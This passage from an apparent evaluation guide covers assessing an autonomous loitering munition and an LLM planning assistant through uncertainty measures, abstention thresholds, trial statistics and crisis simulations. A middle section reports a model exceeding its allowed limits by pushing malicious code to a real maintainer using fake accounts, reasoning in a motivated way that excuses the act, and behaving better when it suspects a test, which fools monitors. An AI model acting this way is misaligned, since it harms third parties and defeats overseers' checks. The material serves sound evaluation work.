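More recent work casts doubt on the split between the two kinds of estimate. *Position (2025)*, a paper about language-model agents, reviews evidence that aleatoric measures detect unfamiliar input about as well as epistemic ones do, and that epistemic measures predict disagreement among human labellers about as well as aleatoric ones do. One reason is that networks often give flatter scores to unfamiliar pictures, which raises the average entropy. High average entropy over snow therefore does not show that the camera is at fault or that more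 training pictures would not help.

Researchers usually have to judge these measures indirectly, because nobody knows the true amount of each kind of uncertainty in real data. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues that constructs problems where the true amounts are known. In their own experiments, Alamri and colleagues trained each network 100 times on an artificial two-class problem with known probabilities. Networks trained on few examples were overconfident, and their predictions were far from the true probabilities. With more data, their predictions improved and their uncertainty rose. So if the munition's developers retrain the recogniser on more data and its scores become less certain, the new version may well be better.

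These tests mostly used photographs, text and artificial problems, so they don't measure how well calibrated a weapon is. But they are a reason for the assessor to demand calibration results from the intended conditions of use for each method the munition relies on.

### Is the split well defined?

A coin toss is the standard example of aleatoric uncertainty. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs (2025)* notes that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance, so the same uncertainty becomes epistemic in a more detailed model. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI (2026)* says more generally that a richer model may explain what a simpler one treats as noise. *JUCAL (2026)* says that measuring an extra feature can reduce "aleatoric" uncertainty. If the munition had a heat sensor, for example, it might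 be able to tell a tank from a truck through a dust cloud that blocks cameras.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for at least four things: a model's uncertainty, how much of it new data would remove, how accurate the model is, and how varied the data are. They add that disagreement between models only estimates how far uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. In simple simulations, that estimate could be far off when data were few, even though the model was correct and the calculation exact. Disagreement was still useful for choosing which examples to label next, so the munition's engineers can use it to choose pictures for labelling, but they shouldn't use it to forecast how certain the recogniser will become.

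*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind (2026)* raises a harder objection. It proves that some uncertainty is neither random nor reducible by collecting more of the same data. Suppose a new kind of vehicle appears in the munition's area, always under a tarpaulin, and either all of them are armoured carriers or all are grain wagons. Nothing about this is random, so the uncertainty is not aleatoric. No number of aerial pictures would remove it, but one person lifting one tarpaulin would settle it for every such vehicle. An assessor who orders more of the same pictures whenever the networks disagree could waste a year.

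*The frame problem in quantitative practice (2026)* adds a third kind, ontological uncertainty, which concerns whether the categories are adequate. A recogniser whose only categories are "armoured vehicle", "truck" and "background" cannot classify a harvester correctly, however well it is calibrated on those three.

According to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues defended the split in 2026 by arguing that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated set-up, which specifies whether people may add data, sensors or a larger network. They attributed the supposed failures of the split to particular formulas. Alamri and colleagues largely agree, provided that researchers say which resource may change. In their experiments, a network too small for its task showed extra uncertainty that looked like noise because more data could not remove it, but switching to a larger network removed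 it.

For an assessor, both sides can be right. The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is sound when it concerns a stated change, such as whether 5,000 more pictures from one camera would make the networks agree, because engineers can add the pictures and check. It fails when a report gives 60 per cent as the irreducible share of a weapon's uncertainty without naming such a change. Bickford Smith and colleagues would in any case start from the decision the system has to make and the consequences of getting it wrong. They insist that uncertainty alone doesn't show whether to trust a model, so someone also has to compare its predictions with the truth.

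### Failures that nobody can list beforehand

All these measures leave some failures unpredicted. *Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021) describes failures of autonomous systems that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". People know that such failures will happen, but not which, when or how. Problems with data cause these failures. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of UNIDIR's research, lists the most common problems: incomplete data, poor-quality data, false data, and data that differ from those used in development. War tends to produce all of them, partly because the enemy has reasons to supply false data.

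Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* contrasts errors that testing reveals with errors it misses. In a 2020 demonstration, a sensor company's targeting software marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for that error once someone has seen it. If an infrared sensor mistook a cluster of radiators for a group of people, and testing had never revealed the mistake, soldiers would have no reason to suspect it until after the attack. Errors can also spread. Holland Michel imagines a reconnaissance drone wrongly reporting that an area has very few civilians, and soldiers acting on the report without time to check it.

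The munition's assessor can reduce the number of surprises but can't eliminate them. A detector may flag a vehicle that nobody thought to test, but only if the vehicle is unusual in a way the detector measures. It will not flag radiators whose sensor readings resemble those of people, because it treats such readings as ordinary.

Spazian and colleagues write that it may be impossible to hold people responsible for a failure they could not specifically have foreseen. But they add that everyone knows autonomous systems fail, and that this knowledge might itself be a reason to expect harm. An assessor does not solve this problem by writing "unforeseen failures are possible", because that is true of every such weapon and gives a commander no guidance on how to use a particular one.

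### Requiring justified belief

Engineers can measure a system's uncertainty without deciding how much is acceptable. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, looks for a standard in epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. On the traditional account, a soldier knows that someone is a civilian if the soldier's belief is both true and justified. The requirement for justification rules out lucky guesses. For example, a soldier who believes a man is a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating him may be right, but only by luck, because the organisation also treats wounded fighters.

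A justified belief can be true by luck. Devitt imagines a tank crew whose normally reliable data feed shows civilians in front of a building. An enemy has faked the feed, but by coincidence there really are civilians there. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed that knowledge must track the facts, so the crew knows civilians are there only if it would not have believed this had there been none. This crew fails the test because the faked feed would have convinced it anyway. Engineers can apply the same test to the recogniser by replacing the tank in a picture with a truck and leaving the dust unchanged. If the recogniser's score for "tank" stays high, it was not tracking the tank.

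Devitt then considers three standards. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if nobody can explain the process, so this standard suits a network that engineers can test but not interpret. Virtue epistemology also requires that the belief be right because of the system's competence. If a gust of wind carries an archer's poor shot into the bullseye, the archer has succeeded by luck, and so has a recogniser that finds a tank by its dust. Within virtue epistemology, the philosopher Ernest Sosa distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which is skilled but unreflective, from "reflective" knowledge, which includes an understanding of how the belief came about. Under Bayesian epistemology, beliefs come in degrees, and one may act on a rational belief that falls short of knowledge.

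Devitt would combine the last two. A drone could navigate and classify what it sees on rational belief, because mistakes in those tasks have minor consequences. Before it used lethal force, it would need reflective knowledge, with several levels of checking and "appropriate human input and control". Such a drone might normally rely on its camera, other intelligence and a human operator. If it lost communications, the camera alone might not justify an attack, and the drone might have to withdraw.

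The proposal sets the burden of proof according to the harm an error would do, which a single threshold of 0.9 can't do. Its weak point is measurement. Devitt suggests that layered probabilistic models might one day amount to reflective knowledge, but doesn't say how competent a weapon would have to be before anyone released it. An ensemble and a detector check the recogniser's output, but they are built from the same training images and can fail on the same inputs. The example munition also has no human input after launch, so it would probably fail Devitt's standard for lethal action unless the operator's knowledge of the area could make up for what the machine lacks.

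Writing later as Kate Conroy, the same author was more guarded about the standard itself. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, says that machine learning systems can be very unreliable, though weapons with a narrow range of tasks can be highly reliable. What counts as "predictable enough" is likely to be subjective and to vary with military aims. Conroy also doubts that focusing on predictability will prevent the worst outcomes, because people planned some of the most shocking recent harms and the software did what they asked.

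### When to hold fire, and what it costs

If p is the probability that an object is a lawful target, an attack has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, where W is the cost of striking a wrong object. Holding fire costs p × M, where M is the cost of missing a target. Attacking is cheaper only if

p > W / (W + M).

Setting a threshold of 0.9 therefore means treating a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed tank, and setting it at 0.99 means treating it as 99 times as bad. This holds only if the scores are calibrated. If only 60 per cent of objects with a score of 0.9 are tanks, the developers have in effect treated a wrong strike as 1.5 times as bad as a missed tank, probably without noticing. No such ratio makes an unlawful attack lawful, but calculating it shows how the developers have weighed the two errors, which is not obvious from the threshold alone.

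Abstention rules can also use the other measurements. The following figures are invented, for a trial with 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles.

| The munition attacks if | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| one network scores the object above 0.9 | 95 | 10 |
| all five networks score it above 0.9 | 85 | 5 |
| all five do, and the detector raises no alarm | 70 | 3 |

Requiring agreement spares five civilian vehicles but misses ten more tanks, or two tanks for each vehicle spared. Adding the detector spares two more vehicles but misses another 15 tanks, or 7.5 for each. Someone who holds to the ratio of nine would accept both rules, while someone who set it at five would accept only the first. The people who choose the rule therefore need to state their ratio before they see the results.

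The harm from a missed tank depends on what happens next. The tank may go on to shell a town, or the commander may attack it with artillery that endangers more civilians than the munition would have. If another crew can check the target an hour later, holding fire does little harm. The munition can't be held back for advice and has to come down after 30 minutes, so its designers must also plan for an unused warhead.

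Over snow, a munition with a cautious threshold might attack almost nothing. That would be correct, but users would come under pressure to lower the threshold so that the weapon would attack again, when its scores were least reliable. The developers should therefore set the threshold before the munition enters service and allow changes only after new tests.

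## Assess reasoning done by a language model

The example munition contains no language model, but the people who launch it might use one. Suppose a headquarters uses a general-purpose language model as a planning assistant and lets it search maps and databases. The assistant reads the day's reports and recommends whether, where and when to launch the munition. A person still decides, so the assistant is not an autonomous weapon, but its text may determine which areas that person considers and what they believe about who lives there.

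An assessor can't test the assistant the way they test the recogniser. The recogniser answers one question about a picture, and people can check the answer by looking at the vehicle. The assistant takes in whatever text the staff supply and may write almost anything in reply. "Should we launch now?" often has no agreed answer, since competent officers may differ. The assessor can still measure whether the advice changes when something relevant changes and stays the same otherwise.

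### Documented and proposed uses

Armed forces already use language models for work close to the use of force. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the American military's uses of the company's model, Claude. Claude also sorted and analysed intelligence inside Maven, a data platform run by Palantir, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the BBC. In August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a general AI portal that already offered Gemini, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

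None of these accounts describes a language model that selects and strikes targets by itself. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's contracts had never included fully autonomous weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It adds that models may still shape the assessments and options that reach the people who decide. The planning assistant would have that kind of influence.

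### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. At each step the software applies a softmax to the scores of all the possible next tokens and draws one at random. For token i with score z_i, the probability is

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. The formula is the one for temperature scaling, but here the users choose T to make the text more or less varied.

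Suppose the assistant's recommendation depends on whether it outputs "launch" or "wait", and "launch" scores 2 more than "wait". The probability depends only on this difference, so at temperature T the probability of "launch" is 1 / (1 + e^(−2/T)). The table also gives the chance that five runs all agree and the chance that "wait" appears at least once in 20 runs.

| Temperature | "Launch" | "Wait" | Five runs agree | "Wait" appears in 20 runs |
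|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% | 91% | 30% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | 53% | 92% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% | 21% | over 99% |

At a temperature close to zero, the assistant would nearly always write "launch". It would look more decisive, but its scores for the possible words would be unchanged, and an assessor who tested only at that setting would not learn that it could write "wait" at a higher temperature. A low temperature also doesn't guarantee identical output, because the arithmetic on a shared server can vary with the load.

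Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The scores for "launch" and "wait" then depend on the reasoning already sampled, so one run may reach the final word with odds of nine to one and another with even odds. Because every step contributes to the variation in the advice, an assessor can't work out that variation from the scores at the last step alone.

### Small risks over many steps

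A planning task can take dozens of steps, such as searching a database, reading a report or measuring a distance. Suppose that each of 20 steps has a 2 per cent chance of departing from the expected course, for instance by taking yesterday's report for today's. If the steps are independent, the share of runs with at least one departure is

1 − 0.98^20 ≈ 0.33.

With 100 steps it is 87 per cent. To keep it below 5 per cent over 20 steps, the engineers would have to reduce the risk at each step to about a quarter of one per cent.

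The steps in a real run are rarely independent. A later step may correct an earlier one, as when the assistant reopens the report and finds the date. But an early mistake also becomes part of the text that all later steps start from, and assistants that read one another's messages can pass it on. The engineers should therefore measure the error rate over complete runs instead of calculating it from the error rate of a single step. They should also count separately the departures that changed the final recommendation, since many will not affect it.

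### What crisis simulations have found

Researchers have tested language models in invented crises since at least 2024, and Jensen and colleagues summarise the early work. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had models play invented nations and found that most of them escalated, suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Some entered arms races, which in rare cases ended in the use of nuclear weapons. Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found that rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again unchanged, changed the decisions. These models are long out of date, so the results are mainly useful for showing which problems to look for.

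In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne described the options in words, without numbers to show which was more severe. The models also announced an action, which didn't have to match the one they chose.

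Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation's random accidents pushed an already extreme choice to the top of the scale. No model picked any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

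The most useful result for an assessor is that GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. Its opponents had often come to expect restraint, and an assessor who had watched only the open-ended games would have expected it too. Payne notes that the deadlines were part of the scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. An assessor also can't tell from the tournament how repeatable the behaviour is, because the six games between each pair of models covered different crises.

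Jensen and colleagues measured repeatability on a large scale. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times at a temperature of 1, with the options in a new random order each time, which gave about 380,000 responses.

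All five runs agreed on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, somewhat less often than in the launch-or-wait example at the same temperature. The figure ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something non-nuclear in others. This matters more than disagreement between nearly equivalent options, such as threatening conventional force and using a little of it, which would be harmless. DeepSeek switched between nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42 per cent of the prompts, and these prompts produced 78 per cent of its nuclear answers. A tester who ran each prompt once might easily have got a different picture of which crises lead DeepSeek to a nuclear answer.

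Changes to the question also affected the answers. Averaged over the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States in otherwise identical situations. Sentences stating that the nation's survival was at stake and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response increased the share for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM, and didn't significantly lower it for any model. Jensen and colleagues also cite work by Touchent, in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese instead of English.

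Differences in the responses between countries aren't necessarily a fault, because countries have different nuclear policies. Some threaten early nuclear use, whereas China's policy is never to use nuclear weapons first, which a quarter of the reviewed responses on its behalf mentioned. It is harder to defend responses that change with the language, because the crisis is the same in both languages.

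A model can also be consistent without having good judgement. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of responses. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human comparison, so it can't show whether a panel of generals would have agreed more often. It also makes models choose from a short list. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses, and their own proposals mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them. The planning assistant writes free text, so assessing it requires people to read and classify the recommendations as well as a program to count them.

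### Written reasoning and what drove the answer

An officer who doubts the assistant's advice can read the reasons it wrote. The assistant generates those reasons by sampling text, just as it generates the answer. The reasons can affect the answer because each new token depends on the text before it. But they may omit other things that affected the answer, and the answer might stay the same even if the reasons were wrong.

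In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on a hacking exercise against a simulated network. The models had live internet access, and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. Mythos 5 overstepped in 21 per cent of its runs and the other models together in about 1 per cent, so the overall rate of 8 per cent describes none of them well.

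In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model had written that the maintainer was a simulated character in the exercise. AISI reported no real-world harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the earlier text with a summary so that the model doesn't run out of room. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider. They let the model resume its task from the edited summary, with a simulator in place of the internet. In separate runs, they gave it the same summary and asked it directly about the maintainer.

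After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. But when it resumed the task, it attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 runs. The false belief can't fully explain the attacks if they continue after it disappears from the model's answers.

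Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would do harm. The apparent size of this gap between answers and actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

The researchers also listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged plainly invalid and counted how often the models used them when asked about the maintainer. In one such argument, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding tool as a sign that an AI ran the project, although human programmers who use such tools keep the same kind of file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also allowed the task to continue. The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that it is caused by training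 that favours finishing the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

Reading a model's reasoning is still worthwhile, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they could not have understood the incident without it. But a monitor that accepts the model's stated reasons may miss the cases that matter most. In a separate, similar incident at Anthropic that also involved Mythos 5, the company's own monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning would have excused it. In AISI's experiments, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so in many attacks a monitor would have had none to read.

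The evidence comes from hacking exercises and may not apply to military planning, but the method does. Suppose the assistant recommends a launch, and its stated reason is that a depot has been empty of civilians since Tuesday. The engineers can change that report so that 40 civilians are sheltering in the depot, and run the case again. If the assistant still recommends the launch, its recommendation did not depend on the stated reason. The engineers can also change a fact that the stated reasons don't mention and that should make no difference, such as the nationality of the people nearby, and see whether the recommendation changes.

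Evaluators should also test the assistant's answers to direct questions separately from its actions during a task. The assistant may answer correctly when asked whether it is acceptable to strike beside a crowded market, but that is weak evidence of what it will recommend at the end of a long task in which the market is mentioned only once, in the middle of the fortieth report it reads.

### Models that recognise a test

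AISI's researchers then built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models on them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. A successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 per cent, and the later Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

The improvement may be partly illusory, because the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, and models that suspected this generally didn't attack. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. Järviniemi and colleagues do not confidently attribute the lower rates to training.

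A test could understate how often the planning assistant would make unacceptable recommendations in war. Suppose it makes them in 5 per cent of the cases it treats as real, and never when it detects a test. If it detects four tests in five, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5 = 1 per cent, a fifth of the rate in war.

A simulation can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 per cent of the simulated runs, but in 89 per cent it stated that the results from its tools were fabricated, and it might have been more careful with a real person's project. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, partly because some models write that they are in a simulation even when they are in real use. This is a particular danger for a military assistant, because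 exercises imitate the reports and message formats of war as closely as they can. A model trained on exercise material could mistake a real war for another exercise.

Engineers can't fully prevent a model from recognising a test, but they can make it harder by building tests from real past messages, with the usual gaps and spelling mistakes. They can also ask the model after the run what the task was for. Mythos 5 wrote about a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs but named it as a purpose in 45 per cent of answers to that question, so a model may have noticed a test even if its written reasoning doesn't mention one. Some of those answers may be guesses prompted by the question. If the runs in which the model suspected a test went better than the others, the engineers should report the two groups separately, because a combined average would hide the difference.

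### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A public dispute arose in 2026 over whether language models are reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

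In his statement of 26 February, Amodei based the exception for mass surveillance on democratic principle and the exception for fully autonomous weapons mainly on technical grounds. He wrote that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that nobody could rely on them to exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but by his account the Pentagon had not accepted.

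The Pentagon's case is stronger on who should decide than on reliability. Amodei accepts that the department, rather than private companies, makes military decisions. Demanding the contractual right to use a model for all lawful purposes doesn't imply that the model is ready for all of them, because the armed forces could have that right and still reject a particular weapon after testing it. A buyer also has reason to worry about depending on a supplier whose terms forbid lawful uses. But a supplier knows things about its model that the buyer may not, and a buyer under wartime pressure may test less than it should.

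Amodei's claim is also hard to check because it includes no error rate and no standard for how reliable a model must be. A model that is too erratic to choose targets in a town might be adequate against missiles over open sea, where fewer things can happen. The crisis simulations and the AISI study support his caution about open-ended tasks, but neither tested a weapon.

When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate legal designations, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful and, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, called the Pentagon's treatment of the company retaliation. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its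 systems a national-security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal. Neither ruling settled whether a language model can safely run a weapon.

The Pentagon had meanwhile begun to replace Claude with models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. 정 reports that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took until early October because Claude was part of so many systems.

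Newer models have not settled the technical question. They are more capable, but AISI's results don't show that conduct improves with capability. In the simulated exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but its successor GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent. GPT-5.5 had not tried mostly because of practical obstacles, and a more capable model gets past more of those. The rates for Anthropic's models fell sharply after Mythos 5, but the reasons are still disputed. On this evidence, Amodei's verdict still looks sound for weapons that would depend on open-ended reasoning, though testing a particular model on a narrow task could overturn it for that task.

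### What to vary and what to record

Testing the planning assistant means testing the model together with its instructions, documents and tools. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with these additions may behave differently from the bare model they tested, so benchmark results can't replace tests of the assistant.

| Condition | What to vary | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The version in use and any planned replacement | Exact version, temperature and other settings, date |
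| Prompt | Wording, language, order of options, country, deadline | The full text, including standing instructions |
| Context | Outdated or conflicting reports; a summary in place of the full history | Everything the model read, including its own summaries |
| Tools | A missing database; a late or wrong search result | Every request and every reply |
| Repeated runs | Nothing: run the same case again from the start | Every answer, refusal and failure, with the written reasoning |

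The repeated runs should come first, because they show how much the advice varies when nothing has changed. Suppose the assistant recommends a launch in 44 of 50 runs with the original wording and in 41 of 50 after a rewording. Two sets of 50 runs with the same wording would often differ by that much, since the standard deviation of the difference is about three. A fall from 44 to 25 would be very unlikely to happen by chance, and the engineers would have to find out which words caused it.

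Answers to the same scenario tend to resemble one another, so repeated runs of one scenario are not independent tests. Jensen and colleagues therefore averaged the results within each scenario before comparing models. An assessor with time for 1,000 runs will usually learn more from 100 scenarios with ten runs each than from 20 scenarios with 50 runs each.

Before the tests begin, officers should write down which changes to the input should alter the model's advice. New evidence of civilians in the area should alter it, but reordering the options should not. A deadline is harder to judge, since it may justify a faster decision without justifying a more violent one. If the officers decide only after seeing the results, they can find a reason for almost any change in the advice.

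## Test the weapon and calculate what the tests leave open

A commander who launches the munition needs to know how often it attacks the wrong thing, and only trials of the whole weapon can show that. The engineers have already replayed recordings, looked for interactions between the parts and measured how uncertain the scores are, so they have a fair idea of where the weapon may fail. They now have to turn the trial results into a figure the commander can use, such as "fewer than 1 wrongful attack in 100 flights", and state the conditions in which it holds.

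### Conditions and failures

A description such as "rural terrain, all weathers" is too vague to test. People have to be more specific when they write a scenario. UNIDIR published its compendium of scenarios in June 2026, with guiding questions on humanitarian law. According to UNODA, the scenarios cover air, land and sea, and include conflicts between states and conflicts with armed groups. The compendium supports operational and technical analysis as well as legal analysis, so testers can use the same scenario format.

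Suppose planners expect an armoured column to retreat at dusk, in October, along a road that passes a village. Testers can vary each of these details.

| Detail of the scenario | What the testers vary |
|---|---|
| Road through farmland in October | Dry or wet ground; harvesters at work or absent |
| Village beside the road | Buses, parked lorries, people on foot near the vehicles |
| Dusk | Light, from full day to near darkness |
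| Retreating column | Abandoned tanks; crews who have surrendered |
| Enemy that expects air attack | Covered vehicles, decoys, movement among civilian traffic |

A catalogue of scenarios doesn't show how often each situation will arise, as a representative sample would, so planners have to estimate that separately. Their estimate affects the final figure as much as the trials do.

The testers then decide what to count. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, defines an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. For the munition, this would include striking a lorry, striking outside the marked area, or striking a tank with a family beside it. The testers need to count missed tanks separately, because in a combined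 count a munition that hardly ever attacked could look as good as one that attacked accurately.

The recogniser's accuracy cannot replace these counts. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. The lorry that inherits a tank's scores is an example, since the recogniser labels it correctly. Conn, Assaad and Tessier (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, propose that testers check whether each autonomous capability works and how it interacts with the others. They also ask whether a system that recognises people can tell that someone is wounded or surrendering. Testers have to stage such cases, because they seldom arise by chance on a test range.

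### A limit from trials without failure

Suppose each test flight has the same chance p of a wrongful attack, whatever happened on the other flights. The chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n. After n clean flights, the testers look for the value of p at which so clean a record would have been a 5 per cent stroke of luck:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 the formula gives 298.07, so 299 flights without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 or more with 95 per cent confidence. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of flights.

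| Wrongful-attack rate to rule out | Clean flights needed | Time at 20 flights a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 150 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 41 years |

The 95 per cent confidence level describes the test procedure. A munition with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 would complete 299 flights without a failure slightly less than 5 per cent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this munition's failure rate is below 1 in 100. That probability would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

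Commanders should also treat this limit as an upper bound. After 2,995 test flights with no wrongful attacks, an army still cannot rule out a true rate just under 1 in 1,000, or about five wrongful attacks in 5,000 launches.

If there is one wrongful attack during testing, the testers need 473 flights to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. They have to choose the test plan beforehand, because a developer who is allowed to keep repeating a failed series with the same munition will eventually get one without failures. At a true failure rate of 1 in 100, fourteen attempts at 299 flights give about an even chance of at least one series without failures. If the developers retrain the recogniser after a failure, the testers have to start counting flights from zero again.

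### What counts as a separate trial

The formula is valid only if each flight adds new information. Replaying one recording 299 times adds none after the first run if the software is deterministic. Real flights can be almost as repetitive. Suppose the testers fly ten times a day for 30 days, and each day's weather and vehicle layout determine whether all ten flights succeed or all ten fail. The 300 flights then amount to 30 trials, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent, although a report that counted them as 300 trials would give it as 1 per cent.

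Real flights fall somewhere between the two extremes. Testers can't tell where from a record without failures, because they would need to see whether failures cluster on particular days. They can reduce the problem by changing the range, the vehicles, the drivers and the time of day as often as possible. They can then calculate the limit twice, once by flights and once by days. The larger the gap between the results, the more the claim depends on the flights being independent.

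The unit matters too. If the rate is 1 in 1,000 for each civilian vehicle the munition sees, and it sees 200 on a flight, the chance of at least one wrongful attack is

1 − 0.999^200 ≈ 0.18,

or almost one flight in five. This assumes that the munition can attack any of the 200 and that its errors are independent. "One in a thousand" can therefore describe a fairly safe weapon or a very dangerous one.

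### Averages that hide the towns

Suppose the munition makes a wrongful attack in 0.1 per cent of test scenes in open country and in 5 per cent of scenes in towns. If town scenes make up 5 per cent of the test set, the reported rate is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% = 0.345%.

If the army then uses the munition equally often over towns and open country, the rate is

0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%,

more than seven times as high. The munition hasn't changed, and neither has its behaviour in either kind of terrain.

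A statistical limit does not protect against this. A set of 299 scenes in the original proportions would contain about 15 from towns, and the munition would complete the set without a failure roughly one time in three. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1 in 100, which is true of that mixture but much too low for a town.

The remedy is to test each kind of terrain separately and calculate a separate limit for each. In 299 town scenes, the munition would almost certainly fail at least once. Planners can then weight the separate results by the expected use. If they can't forecast the mixture, the commander of an operation in a town should use the figure for towns. This approach costs more because each category needs enough trials of its own, and a category such as "towns" may still contain a dangerous mixture of market days and empty streets. Conn and colleagues describe the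 same trade-off in test data, where coarse data limit what the tests can show and finer data take more time and money.

### A million combinations

Terrain is only one condition. Suppose the testers list 20 conditions, such as snow, smoke, dusk or a bus nearby, each present or absent. These conditions can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. Flying once for half an hour in each combination would take about 60 years without a break, and a single flight reveals little about the combination it tests. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 in every combination separately would take about 314 million flights. A Pentagon information sheet, CDAO's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Test & Evaluation* (2022), calls testing all operating conditions "impossible".

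Covering designs recover some of what the testers can't try in full. The six integration tests that cover every combination of any two among ten conditions are one example. For pairs among 20 conditions, eight flights are enough:

1. Switch every condition on in flight 1.
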